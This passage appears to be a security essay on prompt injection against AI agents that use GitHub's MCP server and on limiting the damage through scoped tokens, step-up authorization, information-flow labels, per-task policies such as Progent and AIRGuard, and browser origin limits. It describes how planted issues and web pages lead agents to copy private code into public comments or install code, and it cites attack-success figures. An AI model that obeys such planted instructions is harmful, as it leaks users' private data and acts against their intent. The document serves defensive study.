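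Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has complied or how long the file had been there, and it hasn't connected to the server. The number 531 therefore counts places where an agent could come across the text, and there may be no victims. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded address, 521 were in two neighbouring ranges belonging to one hosting provider, which points to a single operator or shared software rather than 531 separate attackers. Most of the sites were parked, newly registered or devoted to gambling, so a coding agent has little reason to visit them. Only 20 were in the top million of Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity.

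So far the evidence shows an attempt to obtain code, but not that anyone obtained it. Antipov calls this theft, which is a natural reading given that somebody registered the server's domain only on 1 November and then spread the file widely.

It wouldn't be surprising if some agent had followed such instructions. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that agents inside companies had installed code named in web documentation. The researchers had found 120 domains whose files for AI readers referred to unclaimed names, which a criminal could have claimed. Installing code is a local change, not a remote write, and the documentation wasn't necessarily malicious when written. But the case shows agents in ordinary use acting on what a website recommends.

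### How often agents obey

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but doesn't show how often an agent will obey hidden instructions. The researchers choose the target, can change the hidden text after a failure, and publish once the attack works. The published result would look the same whether the agent obeys every time or one time in a thousand.

Assessing this risk requires an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but the rate means little without the test conditions. An attacker who can revise the text after each refusal will succeed more often than one who has to reuse a fixed list. An agent with an approval prompt and a content filter will resist more attacks than the same model without them. Some testers count an attack as successful if the model mentions the planted instruction, while others require it to request the forbidden action or complete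 it.

Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models and counted the actions they requested rather than those they completed. The rate of attempts ranged from zero to 100%. A finished product may put several checks between the model's request and the service, so its users could face a much lower rate, but the comparison doesn't measure how much lower.

A model that never attempted the forbidden action in the test may still have a true rate above zero. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 trials without an attempt, a true rate of 3% would still be consistent with the results.

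### How a low rate adds up

Even a 3% or 5% success rate is a risk because attackers can try repeatedly. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

Suppose that an agent's safeguards stop 95% of planted instructions, so that each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.05 of success. An attacker plants instructions in ten separate issues, and the agent reads them all. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 40%. For *n* attempts, the general formula is:

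P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

Safeguards that cut the success rate of these attacks from 5% to 0.1% help someone facing ten attempts much more than someone facing thousands.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose a user is equally likely to have either of the two extreme models in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But if the models keep behaving as they did in the test, the true figure is still 50%, because one model refuses every time and the other complies on the first attempt. Repeated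 attempts add less than the formula predicts whenever some agents are consistently more resistant than others.

The formula will underestimate the danger, however, if the attacker learns from failures. Each refusal can reveal something about what the agent will accept, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. A success rate measured in a test with fixed text will then be lower than the real one.

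A developer may reasonably care only about attempts on their own agent, which may be very few, but an attacker who wants anybody's code has a chance with every agent that reads the text. If 1,000 developers' agents read a planted page and each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is about 63%.

Hidden instructions may also attract less attention on a website than on GitHub. A maintainer who finds fifty strange issues in one afternoon can delete them and block the account that posted them. When agents ignore the instructions on a web page, their users may never hear about it, and the page stays up for the next agent.

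## Limiting what a credential allows

An agent that reads enough text from strangers may well eventually follow instructions in it. Its user can limit the damage by giving it a credential with fewer permissions. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

A credential can be limited in four ways:

- which resources it covers, such as one repository or all of them
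- which operations it allows, such as reading issues or changing code
- how long it works
- which client (the program presenting it) may use it

Limiting how long a token lasts and which client can use it mainly hinders a thief who has copied it. These limits do little to stop a misled agent, which is the right client and acts while its token is still valid. Most of the protection against planted instructions has to come from limiting which resources the token can reach and which operations it allows.

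### GitHub's tokens

The oldest option is the classic personal access token, a string that users create in their GitHub settings. GitHub (2022) contrasted it with the newer fine-grained token. A classic token covers every repository and organisation its owner can access and never has to expire. It has no read-only scope for private code, so a classic token that can read a private repository can also change it.

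With a fine-grained token, the user picks the repositories and sets each of more than 50 permissions to "no access", "read" or "read and write". For example, a user can create a token that only allows reading issues.

An app installation token belongs to a GitHub App instead of a person. An organisation installs the app on chosen repositories, and the app requests tokens that expire after an hour. The app can limit a token to fewer repositories or permissions than the installation allows. These tokens suit an agent that runs unattended. The agent's comments appear under the app's name.

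GitHub's MCP server also lets people sign in through OAuth, which GitHub (2025) considers safer than a personal token, partly because the OAuth credentials are short-lived.

| Credential | Resources | Operations | Duration | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token | Everything the user can access | A few broad scopes | Unlimited, unless the user sets a date | Anyone who has the string |
| Fine-grained token | Chosen repositories | Over 50 separate permissions | Usually until a date the user sets | Anyone who has the string |
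| App installation token | Repositories where the app is installed, or fewer | The app's permissions, or fewer | One hour | Issued to one app, but works for anyone who copies it |
| OAuth sign-in | Depends on how the AI company registered its application | Scopes or app permissions | Short, with automatic renewal | Issued to one application, but works for anyone who copies it |

Separate credentials also let an operator cut off one agent at a time. If ten agents share an API key, revoking it stops all ten. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys.

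### Settings of GitHub's MCP server

Users can also restrict the tools that GitHub's MCP server offers to the model. The server groups its tools into toolsets. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, the default sets cover repositories, issues, pull requests, users and general context. Users can also select individual tools. In an example from GitHub (2025), someone who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of 27.

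Other settings exclude particular tools or turn on read-only mode, which removes all write tools, even those the user has requested by name. Lockdown mode hides contributions made to public repositories by people who can't push to them, much like the filter that DevClass called crude.

GitHub (2026) explained in January that the server looks up a classic token's scopes and hides the tools they don't cover. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and leaves GitHub's API to refuse calls that the token doesn't allow. GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* adds that the server also shows every tool for app installation tokens. A maintainer may therefore see a tool for merging pull requests even when their token can't merge anything. This is harmless because the API enforces the limit.

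The server's settings give weaker protection than the token's own limits because the settings apply only to calls that go through that server. A coding agent that finds the token in a local file can use it to call GitHub's API directly, much as the PocketOS agent did with a token for Railway. The settings also select which tools are available but don't limit which repositories those tools can change. A tool such as `issue_write` takes the repository's name as an argument, so the token has to set that limit.

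### One agent, three tokens

Suppose the maintainer of a public gardening app wants an agent to read its new issues every morning, label them and ask for any missing details. The maintainer also has private repositories containing customers' data. A stranger then files an issue that misleads the agent.

| What the misled agent tries | Classic token with `repo` | Fine-grained token with issue-write on this repository | Read-only token for this repository |
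|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a private file into a public comment | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent can't read the file | Fails |
| Push code or merge a pull request | Succeeds wherever the maintainer could do it | Fails | Fails |
| Change a workflow file | Fails, unless the token also has the `workflow` scope | Fails | Fails |
| Close or relabel genuine bug reports | Succeeds in all the maintainer's repositories | Succeeds in this repository | Fails |
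| Post a misleading comment in the maintainer's name | Succeeds in any repository where the maintainer may comment | Succeeds in this repository | Fails |

The fine-grained token makes by far the biggest difference for the least trouble. The agent can still do its whole job, but it can't leak the customers' data or touch the code. (This assumes that the agent has no other source of private data. If it can also read the maintainer's email, it could still paste a message into a comment.)

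With a read-only token, the agent can't label issues, but it can give the maintainer a list of suggested labels. That may be enough for a project that gets three issues a week.

An agent that can only write to issues can still do a good deal of harm. It might post a comment asking which version of the app crashed, or one directing worried users to a fake download. Both comments use the same token, tool and repository and differ only in their text. In some projects, adding a label can also start a deployment.

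Smaller scopes wouldn't solve this. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers an operator, such as "initiate a transfer", whereas a task calls for an operation, which is an operator with particular values. The maintainer wants the agent to ask about missing details on the issue it has just read. Even if GitHub divided its 50 permissions much more finely, none would be limited to asking that question on that issue.

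### Starting small and asking for more

Users often can't predict which permissions an agent will need. MCP addresses this with step-up authorization, in which an application starts with a few scopes and requests more when a server refuses a call.

Suppose the agent uses IssueDesk, the imaginary MCP server for GitHub issues, and has a token that allows only reading. It tries to post a comment. Leaving out the message bodies and some headers, the exchange looks like this:

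```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <token with issues:read>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_comment

HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="issues:write",
  resource_metadata="https://issuedesk.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  error_description="Posting a comment requires issues:write"

POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <token with issues:read and issues:write>
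Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_comment
```

After the refusal, the application adds `issues:write` to the scopes it had already requested and opens the authorization page in the user's browser. If the user agrees, the application gets a new token and repeats the call. Under a pre-release draft of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, applications should retry only a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent.

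The application has to ask for the old scopes again because the server's refusal may list only the scopes the failed call needs. A token with `issues:write` alone might no longer be able to read. Tabata lists this as one of the July revision's clarifications and connects it with long-running tasks, which may need extra privileges as new information arrives. Asking for the old scopes again also makes permissions build up. An agent that needed to write once in March can still write in June, because the step-up procedure includes no way to give a scope back.

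Step-up authorization works best when a request is plainly out of place, such as an issue-sorting agent asking to change code. It works less well when planted text causes the agent to post a comment, because the user sees a request for `issues:write`, which looks reasonable for an agent that sorts issues.

The server also determines which scopes to request after it refuses a call. Model Context Protocol's security guidance allows it to request only the scopes that call needs, to add related scopes that are often used together, or to add any scopes the application may need soon. The guidance recommends the second option, to save the user repeated prompts. But it also lists "bundling unrelated privileges to preempt future prompts" as a common mistake, which a server could easily make by requesting scopes for too many possible future needs.

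Since January 2026, GitHub's own server has been able to request scopes as they are needed from people who sign in through OAuth. But its scopes are so broad that a single request can add much more access than the task requires. In the tool list for version 1.4.0, GitHub (2026) lists `repo` as the required scope both for reading an automated job's log and for starting a job. An agent granted `repo` to read a log can therefore also write to the repositories that scope covers.

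### When the server names no scope

To start with few scopes, an application relies on the server to specify which ones to request. The server should do this when it first refuses a request, before the application has a token. If it doesn't, the application should, under the Model Context Protocol, request every scope in the server's published list, `scopes_supported`.

The guidance gives reasons for requesting a server's full list of scopes, even though this seems to contradict the aim of limiting permissions. An MCP application is a general-purpose program that may connect to services as different as a payroll system and a photo library, so it usually can't determine which of a server's scopes it needs. Requesting the full list lets the authorization server and the user decide on the consent page, without a series of further prompts.

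The rule is sensible if the list is short. `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions, with everything else added by stepping up. But the rule doesn't protect a user whose server lists every scope, which is listed in the guidance as another common mistake. The guidance's example of poor scope design is a stolen token that gives broad access to files, databases and administration because the server listed every scope and the application requested them all.

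The user is then the last safeguard. The guidance warns that people may decline a consent page that lists too many scopes, which protects their data but leaves them without the tool. Others will presumably accept the whole list, since they opened the page to connect something.

### Does the NSA's finding still hold?

In May 2026, the NSA wrote that users of GitHub's MCP server grant it "blanket access" to act for them. The server's tools may then be able to read and write across public and private repositories, without being restricted to particular repositories or operations. The agency says this let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public repositories. Its only source is the Invariant Labs demonstration of May 2025, in which the tools were genuine and a planted GitHub issue misled the agent.

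The finding was already out of date about what the server requires when the NSA published it. In January, GitHub had described how the server works with fine-grained tokens, which can limit an agent to reading issues in one repository.

The NSA's description partly holds as a warning about what users are likely to grant. A classic token with the `repo` scope still gives the agent everything the NSA describes. With OAuth, the agent's access depends on how the AI application is registered, which the user probably never sees. GitHub requires each application to register as either an OAuth App or a GitHub App before it can offer OAuth sign-in. An OAuth App with the `repo` scope can generally use all of the user's repositories, while a GitHub App can reach private repositories only where someone has installed it. MCP's July revision, which the server has supported since shortly before the revision's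 release according to GitHub (2026), doesn't change what `repo` covers.

### One sign-in for every tool

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka and colleagues criticize MCP for having "no per-tool authentication". Once an agent has signed in to an MCP server, it implicitly gains access to every tool there, without a separate credential check for each one. They add that this concentrates power, because anyone who takes over the server gets the combined permissions of all its tools.

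A server that checks only whether a token is valid will accept that token for every tool. MCP lets a server require different scopes for different tools, or for different arguments to the same tool, and refuse a call that lacks them. GitHub's server, for example, publishes the scopes for each tool. But the protocol doesn't require separate scopes, so a developer can follow the specification and still use a single scope that gives access to every tool.

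Even a careful check of each tool wouldn't help with the misleading comment, since the issue-sorting agent has permission to use the comment tool.

### Working out permissions from the task

If users and applications are bad at choosing scopes, a program might do it for them. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that sits between an agent and the services it uses:

1. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make.
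2. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that permits those calls.
3. If the agent doesn't already have them, the user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes and only then attaches the user's real credential, which the agent never sees.

The second step is harder than it looks because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods (the individual functions that programs can call). MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, which is the number of methods it permits, and then solves this problem:

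minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the program chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a plan contains two calls. Scope A permits one call and scope B the other, each along with two unrelated methods, so each scope permits 3 methods. Scope C permits both calls and two unrelated methods, so it permits 4. Picking the tightest scope for each call separately gives A and B, whose counts add up to 6, but the best answer is C.

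The researchers tested MiniScope on the scopes and methods of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox but not GitHub. A language model wrote about 2,600 requests for the tests, because real users' requests are private. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When language models chose the scopes instead, the commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The comparison treats MiniScope's answer as correct by definition.

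In late 2025, six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that the researchers examined requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, was advertised as only reading emails, but it requested permission to change and delete them. Its scopes covered 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough.

The main drawback is extra prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and report that users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on their habits, although someone who always chose "always allow" confirmed only the first few. A simulated security-conscious user saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each method separately. The researchers expect normal tasks to run unaffected, but they measured permissions, running time and prompts, not how many tasks failed.

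MiniScope can catch a misled agent when it needs a scope the user hasn't granted. For example, if an email tells the agent to reply and then delete the email, the user sees an unexpected request for permission to delete. But Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope does not guarantee protection against a different call, or different arguments, within a scope the user has already granted. It would therefore let the misleading GitHub comment through.

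There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope picks an answer by cost and doesn't discuss whether that answer is unique. Suppose an agent has to read one issue, and the available tokens either read issues in every repository or read and write them in just one. Either token is sufficient, and neither one's permissions include all of the other's. The first risks a wider leak and the second risks damage, and counting methods can't settle which risk matters more to the maintainer.

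Two other systems try to derive limits from the user's request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which sets an upper limit on a coding agent's permissions before the agent reads any text from the repository. An instruction planted there comes too late to raise the limit, and any helper agents receive only permissions that fall within it. But a request like "sort the new issues" may not contain enough information to set the limit well.

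PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, goes further and authorises particular operations with their values. *Beyond OAuth* reports that, in its own tests on five sets of tasks, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. This suggests that tight limits needn't make an agent useless when the task is clear. But Surapani and colleagues caution that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests the user didn't intend.

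### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

Narrow permissions can make things worse if they interrupt the user too often. People use agents because they are flexible, and a user annoyed by an agent that stops at every unfamiliar step may create a token that allows everything.

Some evidence supports this objection. Surapani and colleagues note that flexibility tempts developers to give agents broad tools and credentials at the start. Zhu and colleagues report that people who build their own agents often grant too many permissions because configuring each application is complicated, and some effectively give the agent full privileges. Neither observation shows how often people switch to a broader token after a call is refused, which the objection depends on.

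Leaving the agent to choose its own tools doesn't work well either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. A broad token gives such an agent more opportunities to overreach without making it any better at the task.

Some limits also make an agent work better. GitHub recommends enabling only the toolsets a user needs, because a shorter list helps the model choose the right tool and leaves more of its context window for the task. GitHub also offers a read-only mode, and the users who turn it on can evidently work without writes.

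Surapani and colleagues propose judging these systems by how often they refuse legitimate actions and how much they burden the user, as well as by the attacks they stop. That would test the objection properly, but the field hasn't agreed on such measures.

The objection is weakest for agents with a fixed job. The issue-sorting agent needs the same permissions every morning, so its maintainer can create a fine-grained token in five minutes and rarely think about it again. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant that edits a spreadsheet on Monday and books a flight on Tuesday, because no short list of permissions covers its work and each new task may bring another permission prompt.

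## Limiting what an agent may combine in one task

A general assistant may need to read a private repository for one task and comment on a public issue for another, so its token has to allow both. Each permission is fairly safe without the other, but an agent that uses both in one task can copy private content into a public comment. GitHub checks the two requests separately and accepts both.

A token's permissions allow or refuse each call regardless of what the agent did earlier in the task. Under a task-level rule, the decision also depends on the calls the agent has made and the results it has received. For example, the rule could let the agent comment on a public issue only until it reads a private file. GitHub is badly placed to apply such a rule, because it handles each request separately and the agent may have read the private data somewhere else. Software on the agent's side has to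 keep the history. This could be the AI application, the browser, or a gateway that relays every call between the application and its MCP servers.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs published a simple rule of this kind alongside its demonstration on GitHub's MCP server. If *r*(*c*) is the owner and repository that a call names, the rule is:

block call *c*ⱼ if *r*(*c*ᵢ) ≠ *r*(*c*ⱼ) for any earlier call *c*ᵢ in the session

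The first call therefore fixes the repository for the whole session. In the demonstration, the agent began with the issues in a game's public repository, so the rule would have stopped it from opening a private one. The agent might still have followed the planted text, but it would have had nothing private to post. The rule doesn't depend on detecting an attack or identifying which repositories are private.

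It also blocks a lot of ordinary work. Suppose the maintainer of the gardening app asks an agent whether a bug comes from the app or from a weather library it uses. The agent reads the app's code and then can't open the library's repository, although both are public and there is nothing to leak. Correcting the same typo in three repositories would take three sessions.

Like a narrow token, the rule doesn't protect private data that comes from outside GitHub or stop the agent from closing genuine bug reports in the one repository it may use. A search can also return issues from several repositories in one call, so there is no single repository name to compare.

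### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, replaces the repository's name with two more useful facts about the data: who may read it, and whether an outsider could have written it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. Label every piece of data the agent takes in. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or private, or lists its permitted readers.
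2. Carry the labels along. Anything the agent produces gets the more restrictive label of all the data that may have influenced it.
3. Before each tool call, compare the labels with a policy, and then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

When labels list the permitted readers, the second step is to intersect the lists. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and in another Marco asks about them. A reply based on both emails has the permitted readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Under the rule for sending in *Flowsh* (2026), every recipient must be a permitted reader, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own. The labels prevent an ordinary mistake here, even though there is no attack.

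A GitHub task shows how the labels build up. The agent's context is everything available to the model during the task, and it starts as trusted and public. The results below have the labels GitHub uses in its own MCP server, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for Go software.

| Call | Label on the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the branches of a public repository | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Allow |
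| 2. Read that repository's issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allow |
| 3. Read a file in a private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allow |
| 4. Comment on a public issue | None, because the call doesn't run | Untrusted, private | Refuse |

The branches count as trusted because only people who can push to the repository can create them. The private file is trusted as well, but reading it doesn't make the context trusted again, since the context still contains the stranger's issue. At call 4, the policy engine can decide from the context's label and the destination alone, without determining whether the comment contains anything private or whether the issue contained an attack.

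The simplest policy refuses every public write once private data has entered the context. The policy Microsoft describes for GitHub refuses such a write only if the context is also untrusted. If the agent skipped call 2, Microsoft's policy would let it publish release notes drafted in a private repository, while the simplest policy would block them. But Microsoft's policy would also allow a leak caused by the model's own mistake.

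GitHub's server attaches these labels if the application asks for them, but a label by itself doesn't stop a call. At the time of Microsoft's post, GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's assistant, enforced them only through an experimental feature that users had to switch on. The feature covered only some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case, enforces only half of the scheme. According to GitHub Next, it can keep the agent from seeing content by authors below a chosen level of trust, but it merely tracks private data, so it can't yet prevent leaks between repositories. A workflow that answers strangers' issues has to read strangers' text, so the half that GitHub enforces helps it least.

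### SAMOS

In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) puts information-flow control in a gateway called SAMOS. A tool's developer or an administrator gives it two high-or-low labels, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. The gateway tracks a single level for the whole session and updates it after every call.

Ntousakis applies this to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Listing the public issues marks the session as low. When the planted text leads the agent to try to open a private repository, which is marked high, the gateway blocks the read as a violation.

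SAMOS blocks the read, which is one step earlier than in the table above. This keeps the private data away from the model, so the data can't leak through a channel the policy's author forgot, such as a link in the agent's reply. But it also prevents harmless tasks. A maintainer might want the agent to read a public bug report, look up the cause in private code and tell only the maintainer. SAMOS would stop that task at the second step, whereas a rule restricting public writes would let it finish.

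Labels on tools also work poorly for GitHub, because the same tool reads files from both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool so that it reports how confidential each result is, or splitting it in two, which would require the model to choose the right one. He tests SAMOS only on this case and gives no rates for attacks stopped or tasks completed, so the thesis shows that the design can work on GitHub but not how well.

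### Labels that spread to everything

Suppose an agent begins a task by looking up its user's profile. GitHub labels the result private because it includes the number of private repositories the user owns. The agent then reads a public issue, which makes its context untrusted as well as private. Under Microsoft's policy, it now can't comment on that issue without approval, even though the only private information it has learned is how many private repositories the user owns.

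*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Language models make this likely because they process their whole context together, so a careful system has to assume that any input may have influenced any output. Search results have the same problem. GitHub gives a list of issues one combined label, so a single private match makes the whole list private. According to the documentation, this is justified because an agent with all the items in its context can copy any of them anywhere.

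One remedy is to keep the restrictive data out of the main model's context. Willison proposed a way to do this in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also discusses. The main model gets only a placeholder for the stranger's text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers narrow questions about it, such as which version of the app crashed. This works well for the issue-sorting agent, but less well for an agent whose next step depends on a long explanation that only the second model may read.

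*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. The profile lookup would then hardly matter. But an estimate can be wrong, and fixed labels are attractive because the check doesn't depend on a guess.

### Policies written for each task

An agent that has to post one message to one person needs a much narrower policy than "no public writes after private reads". Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write such a policy for each task, while ordinary software outside the agent enforces it. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that somebody has emailed:

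1. Before the agent reads anything, the policy model sees the user's request and allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. This needs more tools, so the policy model proposes a wider policy, which takes effect only after approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model narrows the policy to messages to that name, and Progent applies the change at once.
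4. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

Progent accepts a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, makes this comparison. Planted text may therefore mislead the policy model into proposing a wider policy, but it can't put that policy into effect.

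*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that what an agent reads may inform its decisions but can't authorise them. For each proposed call, it identifies the kind of action, its target, its likely effect and the source that prompted it, then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers the action. It also keeps a record of earlier steps and becomes stricter when they form a risky pattern, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

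The table gives results without and with each system. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) is the source of the figures for useful work under Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. ASB is a similar test with ten kinds of agent. AgentTrap hides attacks in add-on instructions and scripts, and DTAP-150 uses MCP tools in fields such as finance and law.

| System and test | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
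|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| AIRGuard, DTAP-150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| AIRGuard, DTAP-150 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |

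During attacks on AgentDojo, agents with Progent completed 61.3% of their users' tasks, compared with 54.0% for agents without it. This is probably because Progent answers a blocked call with a reminder of the original task. In the last row, Sonnet 4.6's useful work fell by 18 percentage points while successful attacks fell by 6, a trade many users would decline.

Progent's low attack success rates come from its policies rather than its guarantee about widening them. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every wider policy, so the guarantee never blocked anything. Even a policy that the model wrote once and never updated cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and careful human review cut it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval.

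A simpler design may provide much of this benefit. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs and found that a plain list of permitted tools, written by a model, produced much of the improvement. Limits on arguments and on the order of calls added a few percentage points. I expect call order to matter more on GitHub, where the leak uses a comment tool that the list has to include.

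Enforcing rules on an agent stops far more attacks than stating them in its model's prompt. When Qin and colleagues put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%. The full system reduced it to 4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 86% to 75%.

Progent's most worrying result is on tasks whose steps only become clear along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a test made of such tasks, and every defence it tried with GPT-4o prevented a lot of useful work. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran Progent on the same test. GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7%, but both completed under 7% with Progent. A low attack rate there means little, because a system that blocks nearly everything will also block nearly every attack.

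These are old models. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and policies written by people. No attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed 88.5% of office tasks and 59.7% of banking tasks under attack. This is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the AgentDyn result, because AgentDojo's tasks are more predictable and the policies weren't generated automatically.

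### What a browser enforces

Progent checks named tools with structured arguments. An agent that clicks through web pages is harder to check this way, but the browser knows which site each page came from. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a limit based on this, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins. The agent may only read content from the read-only origins, but it may read, click and type on the read-writable ones. An agent collecting a recipe from one site and filling a shopping basket on another would need write access only to the shop.

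The browser can enforce the lists by withholding content. For example, the model never receives an embedded frame from an unlisted site. A gating function, which Chrome shields from web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. For new pages, this function is a variant of Chrome's reviewing model, so the browser enforces the boundary reliably, but the boundary itself depends on a model's judgement.

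Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable list. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits agents to origins relevant to the task, but did not mention separate lists.

By default, WebMCP prevents other sites from seeing or using a page's tools. A developer can list exceptions in `exposedTo`, for instance to let a partner's site use a comment tool when one site embeds the other. Developers can also mark a tool's output with `untrustedContentHint`, which Chrome for Developers describes as a signal that text from outsiders needs more scrutiny.

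| Mechanism | What it controls | Enforced or advisory? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-writable origins | Where the agent may click and type | The browser enforces it |
| Read-only origins | What else the model may read | Designed for the browser to enforce, but absent from the first version |
| `exposedTo` | Which other sites can reach a page's tool | The browser enforces it, but it doesn't restrict the agent |
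| `untrustedContentHint` | How carefully the agent should treat a result | Advisory |

None of these stops an agent from carrying data between two sites that the task needs. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on imitation websites. An agent handled private data on one site, then visited another that contained planted instructions to reveal it. When the second page was an imitation GitHub issue, OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas gave the data away in 12 of 30 runs. The same-origin policy didn't help, because it restricts scripts and the agent had the data in its history.

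Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. In their tests, it eliminated the violations and added 2–6% to the running time.

### When everything happens on github.com

An origin doesn't include anything in an address after the domain and port, so a public repository and a private one on github.com have the same origin. If the maintainer asks a browser agent to answer a public issue, github.com has to be on the read-writable list, and the agent can then open the maintainer's private repositories too. SOPGuard wouldn't warn the user either, because it would label the private file "github.com", which matches the destination.

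The full address names the repository, so a browser that used it could enforce a version of the one-repository rule. But the address doesn't show whether the repository is private, and a less restrictive rule depends on that.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) gets closer by checking the HTTP requests that clicks produce. A website publishes a map from its requests to meaningful actions, such as "add a key to this account", and a browser extension allows only the actions that the task needs. The researchers wrote a map for 51 functions of GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. Their system can let an agent comment on issues and do nothing else on the site. It can also count requests, so that an agent with a $50 limit can't check out two $49 baskets.

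ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from. If a task requires the agent to both read private data and post public comments, ceLLMate has to allow both, so it can't stop the agent from leaking the private data in a comment.

A connector gives the agent's software much better information than a browser does about which GitHub repositories are private. GitHub has this information, and its MCP server can include it as a label with each result. An agent that clicks through the website gets no such labels. GitHub could offer WebMCP tools on its pages, but none of the hints in Chrome's guidance marks a result as private.

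### Who writes the policy

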